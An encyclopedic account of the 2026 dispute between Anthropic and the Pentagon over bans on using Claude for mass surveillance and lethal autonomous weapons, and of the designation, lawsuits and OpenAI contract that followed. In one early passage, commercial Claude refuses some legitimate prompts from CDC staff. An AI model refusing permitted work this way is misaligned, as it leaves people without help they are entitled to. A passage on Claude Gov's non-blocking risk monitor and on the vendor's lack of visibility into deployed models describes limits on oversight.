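# The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the military use of Claude

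## Claude in US defense work before the dispute, 2024 to summer 2025

The dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense is about who decides what the military may do with a commercial AI model. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets with no human making the decision. The government then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products could be used to sabotage or subvert government systems. Anthropic sued, and in August and September 2026 two federal courts reached opposite results.

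Claude had by then been in defense work for about two years. The best public record of that period is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Much of it rests on declarations that Anthropic submitted and the government did not answer. This evidence is weaker than an independent inspection but much more reliable than press reports citing unnamed officials.

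### How Claude reached the military

Claude is a large language model, a system that learns patterns in language from enormous datasets and uses them to produce text. With access to other software, it can also work as an agent, carrying out tasks without a person directing each step. US intelligence and defense agencies began using it in 2024. Late that year, Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a data-analysis company with a large military business, to offer Claude to defense and intelligence customers on Amazon's cloud (Wei and Shu, 2026, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*). In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's versions for national security users, again through partner companies' platforms. Other contractors built Claude into their own products or used it to make them, so its use extended beyond Anthropic's direct contracts.

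Anthropic gained several official approvals in quick succession. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets companies for secret work, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of checks. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, approved Claude under FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services. The approval covered the program's High level and the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, the top grades for sensitive but unclassified information. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists awards with the same ceiling to three other companies, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In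 August Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced that all three branches of government could have Claude Gov.

All of this happened while the two limits were in force. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave weight to that, and found no sign in the government's own record that the Pentagon had identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk before March 2, 2026. A clearance and a cloud certification, however, concern security, and neither amounts to an endorsement of a supplier's contract terms. Still, officials had 18 months to look at the company closely, and nothing in the record suggests that what they found alarmed them.

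It is harder to say how heavily the military relied on Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company was the first frontier developer (a maker of the most capable models) on the government's classified networks. He listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes Claude as "reportedly" the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. The word "reportedly" indicates that the company was relying on outside accounts for a fact about its own product. The Pentagon has not published a full list of how it uses any of these models.

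Anthropic told the court that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. In response, government lawyers cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners to make Claude usable for the agency's work. Judge Lin found no evidence that the agency suspected malice or was unhappy with the fix. The episode illustrates a practical difference between the two products, since commercial Claude refuses some requests that government specialists have good reason to make.

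### What Claude Gov kept of the commercial safeguards

Language models can give answers that their makers did not intend or that reflect mistakes in their training data, and the danger grows when a model acts with little supervision. Commercial Claude has three layers of protection against this. The first is alignment, in which Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably. The second is a set of separate safeguards that monitor use in real time and can sometimes intervene when they detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful. The third is the usage policy, the contract terms in which customers agree not to use Claude for certain purposes.

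Claude Gov had a more limited version of these protections. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that some of them carried over but did not explain how the training differed. It was more specific about monitoring, saying that Claude Gov has a limited safeguard that records a risk score for each prompt, but that Anthropic cannot read the scores and the safeguard cannot block a request or affect how the model behaves. A high score might interest whoever runs the system.

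That left the usage policy as the main limit on how the military could use Claude. The version the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and those two bans had been in the defense policy from the start. The other terms may have been tighter in mid-2025, because by January the two sides had been bargaining for months and Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions. In September 2025, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company's policies still prohibited using its models to make weapons.

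### What Anthropic could see and change after delivery

For a Pentagon deployment, Anthropic hands over a trained model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations before anyone may use the model in operations. Testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with the model's baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not conduct or supervise this testing, but it responds to feedback and requests.

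Once in place, the model does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. To change it, the company has to train a new model that goes through the same testing and replaces the old one entirely. Anthropic supplied the evidence for this and the government did not rebut it, although a Pentagon memorandum of March 2026 had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

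The two limits were therefore contractual promises. If an analyst had loaded bulk records on American citizens into Claude Gov, the model might have refused to work on them, depending on its training. If it had not, Anthropic would have known only if someone told it, and could have stopped the work only through the contract.

Wei and Shu argue that a supplier can still limit a state's control over its own military decisions in several ways, including by restricting use, changing the model between versions, and threatening to withdraw service. Their paper is conceptual and has no inside evidence about Pentagon systems, and the facts in the California case support only part of it. Anthropic could not change a running model unannounced, but it could restrict use. It could also withdraw service slowly by withholding the next model, which a military that has built its work around Claude needs.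 Wei and Shu propose designing military systems so that any one model can be swapped for another and the state owns the rules, the logs and the final approval. If the Pentagon had built its systems that way by 2025, a dispute over one supplier's terms would have mattered much less.

### The Pentagon's own rule on autonomous weapons

Like Anthropic, the Pentagon had a policy on lethal autonomous warfare, Directive 3000.09, which it adopted in 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), dates from January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, corrects news reports that suggest otherwise.

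The directive sorts weapons by what the human operator does. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as some guided missiles, attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has selected. A person watches an operator-supervised weapon and can halt its attack. A fully autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A weapon's class can depend on the orders for its use as much as on its engineering. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that it left the final decision to attack with the operator.

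Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A person has to decide that using the weapon in a given setting is consistent with the law of war and the rules of engagement, but the weapon may then pick its own targets. The US government has described the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, and Just Security attributes much of the confusion about the policy to it.

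The other requirements are more concrete. Weapons must go through realistic testing against an enemy that adapts. They must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must break it off or ask the operator for more input. If a system later changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again. A new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering is one of the first three. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over Claude, held that post in 2026.

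The directive exempts some systems from the senior review, such as supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vessel against incoming attacks by striking objects and not people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need." The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, and Anthropic's defense policy allowed offensive cyber work. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, provided it notifies Congress within 30 days. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the military's use of AI models.

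Anthropic's contract ruled out a use that Pentagon policy allowed, subject to testing and high-level approval. The conflict was still theoretical in 2025. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other frontier model, in an autonomous weapon.

### Political friction in 2025

Anthropic's relations with the White House were worse than its relations with the Pentagon. In January 2025 Amodei called Stargate, an AI investment project backed by President Trump, "chaotic". He also objected when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Anthropic then lobbied against a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Amodei called the proposal "far too blunt an instrument" in a June newspaper article. People in the administration also noticed that the company had hired several former Biden officials.

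Anthropic's most prominent critic was David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who counted the company among the "doomers" pushing for excessive regulation. In October Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they govern, so Sacks was accusing Anthropic of talking up the dangers of AI to win rules that would hold back its competitors. Amodei rejected what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies and pointed to views it shared with Vice President JD Vance. Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from outside, but it did want more regulation than the administration did, while also selling the government as much AI as it could.

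The earlier disagreement most like the 2026 dispute was over law enforcement. In September 2025, two senior officials anonymously told the news site Semafor that Anthropic had turned down requests from contractors working for federal law enforcement agencies. The company's policy barred domestic surveillance, which limited how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. The officials suspected that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively, according to its politics, and kept them vague so it could interpret them broadly. One complained that the company was passing moral judgment on how the agencies did their jobs.

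Anthropic declined to comment, so the published account is lopsided. The charge of vagueness has some merit, because the policy did not define domestic surveillance in a law enforcement setting. OpenAI's equivalent rule prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring permitted by law could be allowed. The charge of political bias is weaker, because the article gave no case in which Anthropic had allowed one agency what it refused another, and it noted that the position had long been in effect. When Amodei publicly defended a ban on domestic surveillance in February 2026, he objected to mass surveillance and argued that laws had not kept up with AI, which is a narrower position than refusing to help the FBI watch a suspect.

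Albergotti's own objection was commercial. An agency that buys Microsoft Office does not have to ask whether it may use Excel to track weapons, and government buyers generally dislike suppliers who allow some uses and not others. They can normally buy elsewhere, but according to the two officials, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work, so contractors who needed one had to accept Anthropic's terms.

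## The demand for unrestricted use, the Venezuela raid and the ultimatum, autumn 2025 to February 26, 2026

In September 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over GenAI.mil, an internal platform that gives military staff commercial AI models for unclassified work. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its Washington, D.C. case, the Pentagon insisted for the first time that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The demand also covered contractors and subcontractors, and it would require Anthropic to drop every restriction in its usage policy. The company gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

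The argument started over GenAI.mil, which is used for unclassified work, although the clause mattered far more on the classified networks, where Claude was the only frontier model. A source told Axios in *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that people doing unclassified work mostly want to make their slides faster.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand department policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, so exempting Anthropic would now have required an exception to his own order. The order appeared in a subsection whose title included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars" (reproduced in Hendrix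 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

Bargaining continued, with Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, trading emails and draft contract language between December 4 and March 4. On January 15, Amodei wrote that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that it was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In a long essay published in January, he also called for "bright red lines" against governments' abuse of AI within democracies.

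### Why Anthropic kept two limits

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare on grounds of reliability. In his statement of February 26, Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them. A mistake could kill civilians or American troops. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the systems' reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

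Nobody can fully predict what a language model will do in an unfamiliar situation. One person close to the talks told Axios that this is harder than finding out how much heat a metal can stand. Engineers can measure a metal's heat tolerance, but they have no comparable measure for a model. Even a rare failure may matter. Axios gave the example of a weapon that can destroy a swarm of attacking drones almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight.

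Anthropic had a similar worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended." But its main objection to surveillance was that AI changes what a government can do with personal data "in ways that existing law was not written to address." Better models would make this problem worse, even though they would weaken the case against autonomous weapons.

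Amodei's example was the records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations that the US government can buy without a warrant. Suppose an agency buys two files from data brokers, the companies that collect and resell such records. One file lists where millions of phones were, hour by hour, and the other lists the websites visited on them. Both files label each phone with a number instead of its owner's name. But an analyst can probably identify the owner of a phone that is at the same house every night and the same office every weekday. The analyst can then combine both files' records for that number and learn that the owner attends a certain mosque, goes to union meetings and has been reading about bankruptcy.

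If an analyst took one working day to match one person's records and write up the results, profiling a million people would occupy 4,000 analysts for a year. The amount of labor has protected people where the law does not, since the agency needs no warrant to buy the records. A model that can do this work removes that protection.

The legality of the finished profiles is less clear. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told Hendrix that such large-scale analysis is at odds with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, but that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has dealt with it directly. If Toh is right, an "any lawful use" clause would already forbid it. But until a court agreed, the government's own lawyers would decide whether the analysis was lawful.

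Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations doubted that the Pentagon was the right target, because watching Americans is outside its traditional job. Toh answered that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is part of the Pentagon. Data brokers sell Americans' and foreigners' records mixed together, so an analyst who runs a model over them for ordinary foreign intelligence will process Americans' data too.

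### The Pentagon's case

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, wrote on February 26 that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, supported this in March, telling Fortune (2026) that the terms the Pentagon wanted were "completely focused on non-American citizens in a war context." However, the phrase "any lawful use" contains no such limit.

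Still, officials refused on principle to sign a promise not to do these things. They argued that the law already bound them and that, within the law, commanders should decide how to fight. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael as saying that a company could not sell the department AI and then not "let it do Department of War things." Hegseth compared the limits to being told that the military could not fly a particular aircraft on a mission.

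A senior official also made a practical argument in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), saying that the edges of both bans were blurred and that negotiating each doubtful case with a supplier was unworkable. More specifically, military planners feared, according to Albergotti's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (2026), that they might build an operation around Palantir's software and discover halfway through that a supplier's terms prevented them from using it. Albergotti recalled reports that Elon Musk had cut off his Starlink satellite service during a Ukrainian operation.

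That comparison is imperfect because Starlink's owner could switch the service off, while Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a deployed model. Any "veto" would have depended on contracts, most likely on Palantir's lawyers deciding that they could not continue. The same lack of control weakens Anthropic's case, since the company could not have seen whether the Pentagon was keeping a promise. Much depended on the Pentagon's good faith, with or without the two limits.

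The Pentagon's appeal to the law is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and senior review, which seriously address concerns about reliability. But the directive does not ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. *Pentagon gives AI firm ultimatum* (Phillips, 2026) quotes an official as saying that "there's always a human involved," but no rule guaranteed this, so the official was describing practice or intention. On surveillance, Anthropic's complaint was that the law itself had gaps, so a promise to obey the law did not answer it.

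### The disputed phone call

Michael's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto came from a negotiating meeting on December 4, 2025. In a declaration to the California court in March 2026, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits.

The version given to the press was more dramatic. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration's view, who said that in early December Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse, because of its ban, to let Claude help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. Amodei supposedly answered that the Pentagon should check with the company during the attack. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026),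 a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a defense official who described an intercontinental ballistic missile instead and placed the meeting in January.

Anthropic called the story "patently false" and said every draft it had proposed allowed Claude to support missile defense. The emails and drafts are in the court record, so this claim is easier to check than recollections of a meeting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence in that record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Judge Lin also noted that, by Michael's own account, the "approval role" he described was an offer to make exceptions. A phone call is unworkable when missiles are minutes away, and Michael had reason to be annoyed if someone proposed it, but the arrangement would still have loosened a ban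 that Anthropic could otherwise have insisted on.

### Claude and the capture of Maduro

On February 13, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in its early-January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The Journal cited "people familiar with the matter" and said the military had accessed Claude through Palantir. Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the story but noted that the agency could not immediately verify it. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cited two sources of its own, who said the military had used Claude during the active operation as well as in the preparations.

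Claude's role in the raid is unknown. Axios could not confirm it and noted only that the military had previously used Claude to analyze satellite images and intelligence. Albergotti reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, but thought it had played "no meaningful role." People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of its custom applications. That figure describes Palantir's products in general, so it is weak evidence of what Claude did in the raid. None of these reports identifies a decision that Claude affected. No Americans died in the raid, but Cuba and Venezuela said that dozens of their soldiers and security personnel did.

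The reports describe no breach of either limit. One source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had always followed its usage policy. Axios' sources later disagreed about whether the company could see enough of the military's use to know. Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude, so its confidence must have rested largely on what customers and partners told it.

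### The question to Palantir

The raid became part of the dispute because an Anthropic employee reportedly asked Palantir afterwards about Claude's role in it. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) relays the Journal's account that the employee asked a counterpart how Claude had been used. A senior administration official told Axios that one executive had asked another whether Claude had been used at all, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot." Albergotti placed the exchange in a regular check-in between the two companies. His source, a senior defense official, said the Palantir executive was alarmed and reported the exchange to the Pentagon.

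Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters." A question at a routine check-in could fit both accounts, in which case the disagreement would be over its tone. Neither Axios nor Albergotti quotes the Palantir executive, so the evidence of disapproval is a defense official's report of another person's impression.

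Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a company that supplies software for military operations, had questioned the use of Claude during an operation. Judge Lin named neither the company nor the operation when describing the incident. The link to Venezuela comes from officials who spoke to reporters and from Michael, on a podcast that Fortune (2026) reported on in March.

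Judge Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection before the Pentagon took any action against the company.

### From a review to an ultimatum

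The government was the first to speak publicly of reassessing the partnership. After the reports about the raid, a senior administration official told Axios that the Pentagon would reevaluate its work with any company that "would jeopardize the operational success of our warfighters." Anthropic said it wanted to keep working on national security. Two days later an official said "everything's on the table," including a complete break, but the military would need an orderly replacement.

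A senior Pentagon official then said in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* that Hegseth was close to labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the government would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand like this." The contract was worth at most $200 million, compared with Anthropic's annual revenue of $14 billion. The label could do far more damage than losing the contract, because military contractors would have to certify that they did not use Claude in their own work, and Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest US companies were customers.

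Amodei went to the Pentagon on February 24. Hegseth brought both his deputy and Michael, along with the department's top lawyer and several other officials, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). One official called the meeting "not warm and fuzzy at all," while another source called it cordial. When Hegseth raised the story about Palantir, Amodei denied that Anthropic had expressed any concern. He also repeated that the two limits had never obstructed the Pentagon's work. According to Albergotti, he repeated that Claude could be used to automate missile defense as well.

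The best account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who was there and whose description the government did not dispute in court. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable." He said nothing about the models being unsafe or insecure. He said he had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27 (some news reports said 5:01). If Anthropic had not accepted "all lawful uses" by then, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act.

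Hegseth's talk of other suppliers was partly a bluff. Before the meeting, a defense official had told Axios "we need them and we need them now," referring to Anthropic.

### The Defense Production Act and the two threats

The Defense Production Act is a Cold War law that lets the president make private companies accept and prioritize particular contracts when national defense requires it. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of vaccines and ventilators. The senior official told Axios that the idea was to use the law to force Anthropic to adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

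This would have been an unusual use of the law. A ventilator maker can move a government order to the front of the line, but Anthropic would have had to supply something it did not sell. One defense consultant suggested that the company could fight the order in court on roughly that ground, since the Pentagon would be demanding custom software rather than a commercial product. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that experts were split on whether the law could apply. Albergotti still thought its use was the most likely outcome, partly because Anthropic could then comply and save face.

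Amodei argued that the two threats were "inherently contradictory", since one labeled Anthropic a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. They were not strictly contradictory, because Hegseth offered them as alternatives and a customer can depend on a supplier it distrusts. Dependence also makes the distrust more worrying. Michael later said he was shocked to learn how much the Pentagon relied on Anthropic, and that this helped bring about the break.

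But the supply chain label concerns possible sabotage, not hard bargaining by a supplier. If Hegseth had believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models, forcing its engineers to build a special one for the military would have been reckless. On that reading, Amodei's argument is strong, and Judge Lin accepted it as evidence that the fear of sabotage was not genuine. However, the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a separate designation on September 25, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

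### The refusal

Amodei answered late on Thursday, February 26, a day before the deadline. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He said the Pentagon had the right to choose another supplier, and that Anthropic would help with the transition and keep Claude available for as long as required. But he refused to drop the two limits, writing that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request."

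Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the dispute could be resolved by simply canceling the contract. Michael was unwilling to settle it that way. Late that night, he accused Amodei on X of having a "God-complex" and of wanting "to try to personally control the US Military."

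## The federal cutoff and OpenAI's agreement, February 27 to March 2026

The two sides kept negotiating through the afternoon of Friday, February 27, and people on both sides thought they disagreed only over a few words about surveillance. The fullest account of the day is *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes in The New York Times, which draws on interviews with a dozen unnamed people. It reports that Trump told Hegseth that morning that he had a post ready ordering agencies to stop working with Anthropic. Trump published it at 3:47 p.m., while Michael was on a call with the company's executives.

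As the call continued, Michael asked Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as location and web-browsing records. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States. But it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on the commercial data. Michael asked for Amodei, who was in a meeting and needed more time. At 5:14 p.m., minutes after the deadline, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

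*Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*, a Washington Post story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Michael was suggesting the bulk-data analysis at the moment of Hegseth's post. It relies on one unnamed person for this, and a single long call could explain both versions. Michael has since partly confirmed the subject. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, in the partisan magazine The New American, quotes him as saying on a podcast that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people," though he did not specify Americans.

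A deal that afternoon may not have changed much, since Trump had written his post by the morning and published it more than an hour before the deadline.

### What the two directives ordered

In his post, the presidential directive, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology." He set no end date for the ban and said the government would never do business with the company again. He gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase Claude out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time.

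Hegseth's directive, which he called final, went much further in restricting private business. He ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Anthropic itself was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The bigger danger for Anthropic was that Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had invested billions of dollars in it, also supply the military.

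Civilian agencies did not wait six months. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California collected their internal messages and public announcements:

- The General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, on the day of the directives.
- State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP," "per POTUS."
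- Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday, March 2, that his department was dropping Claude, and it was gone by the end of the week.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders.

### The formal designation and the removal order

After the announcement, Hegseth signed a letter dated March 3 designating Anthropic under Section 3252, a defense procurement law. Anthropic received the letter on March 4. It took effect at once, had no end date and gave the company 30 days to appeal. The letter was far narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services, directly or as a subcontractor, for purchases involving national security systems, but it did not forbid contractors from doing other business with the company.

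In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) relied on this difference when he told customers that the designation covered their use of Claude only "as a direct part of" Pentagon contracts.

Michael was still trying to make a deal. On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the letter, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language, and he said he was running out of time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found this hard to reconcile with the memo Michael had written two days earlier, which called Anthropic an unacceptable security threat. He may have seen the designation as leverage that the Pentagon could still withdraw.

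Amodei wrote on March 5 that the two sides had been having "productive conversations." Michael replied on social media that there were "no active" negotiations, according to Metz in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*. Both statements may have been accurate, because Amodei was describing the previous several days.

In a memorandum, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude and Anthropic's other products from all Pentagon systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. The court dates the memorandum March 5, while CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gives March 6. Contractors had the same deadline to stop using the products on defense contracts. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she limited them to critical national security work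 with "no viable alternative." Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that exemptions could extend past the phase-out "in rare and extraordinary circumstances."

The Pentagon had good reason to leave itself a way out, because US forces were at war with Iran and were using Claude. One source told CBS News that they used it mainly to sift and summarize large numbers of intelligence reports. On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other products, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

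On April 2, a week after a federal judge blocked the designation, Davies issued an almost identical memorandum that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29. The key difference, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that Davies had removed the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk." The Pentagon was still removing Claude but no longer gave that reason. Even finding Claude could be hard for contractors, because software companies build on each other's products and a buyer may not know which ones depend on it.

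### The cost to Anthropic

When Anthropic sued on March 9, its executives gave the court sworn estimates of the damage, which Reuters summarized in *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, published by The Standard. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." Only hundreds of millions of that related to Pentagon work. The rest depended on how other customers reacted, and Rao adjusted the total for how likely each was to take a "maximal reading" of the government's orders. He thought Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar customers.

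The losses executives could already identify were smaller. One partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected sales. Talks with financial institutions on deals worth about $180 million ran into trouble. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another cut a $10 million contract in half. These cases total about $300 million, most of it in sales Anthropic had not yet made.

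More than 100 business customers also contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. When Amodei said on March 5 that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, he was describing the letter's legal reach. The company could still lose billions, because customers such as banks might well have paid more attention to Hegseth's post. Anthropic had an incentive to estimate its losses high because it wanted an emergency court order. Still, the government did not dispute that defense contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude and in many cases were looking to end it.

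### How OpenAI reached its agreement

OpenAI had held its own Pentagon contract since July 2025, but the military could use ChatGPT only for unclassified work. Frenkel and colleagues date the talks on classified use to February 25, the day after Hegseth's ultimatum, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke with Michael by phone. They had a rough framework within a day. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael says he contacted OpenAI after realizing how dependent the Pentagon was on Anthropic. It is therefore unclear who approached whom, but Michael had OpenAI as an alternative by the last call with Anthropic on Friday.

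Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told his staff on Thursday that OpenAI would seek the same limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as Anthropic. In his memo, which the Post reviewed, he described the dispute as being about "control." He and Michael settled the details around 10 p.m. on Friday, and Altman announced the deal that night. He had urged the Pentagon not to designate Anthropic, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

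Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote on X that the agreement gave the Pentagon "all lawful use" and was a compromise that Anthropic had been offered and had rejected. Altman wrote that the agreement contained OpenAI's prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and its requirement that humans be responsible for the use of force. The contract language partly supports both descriptions.

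### What the contract rules out

On February 28 OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behavior. The contract starts with the Pentagon's position, that the department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes," and then sets out the restrictions.

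The weapons clause is weaker than the red line. Under it, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons," but this applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows a weapon to pick its own targets after testing and senior approval, so a drone that had passed that review could fall outside the clause. Anthropic's limit would have covered such a drone. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since it applies only where existing rules require a person's approval.

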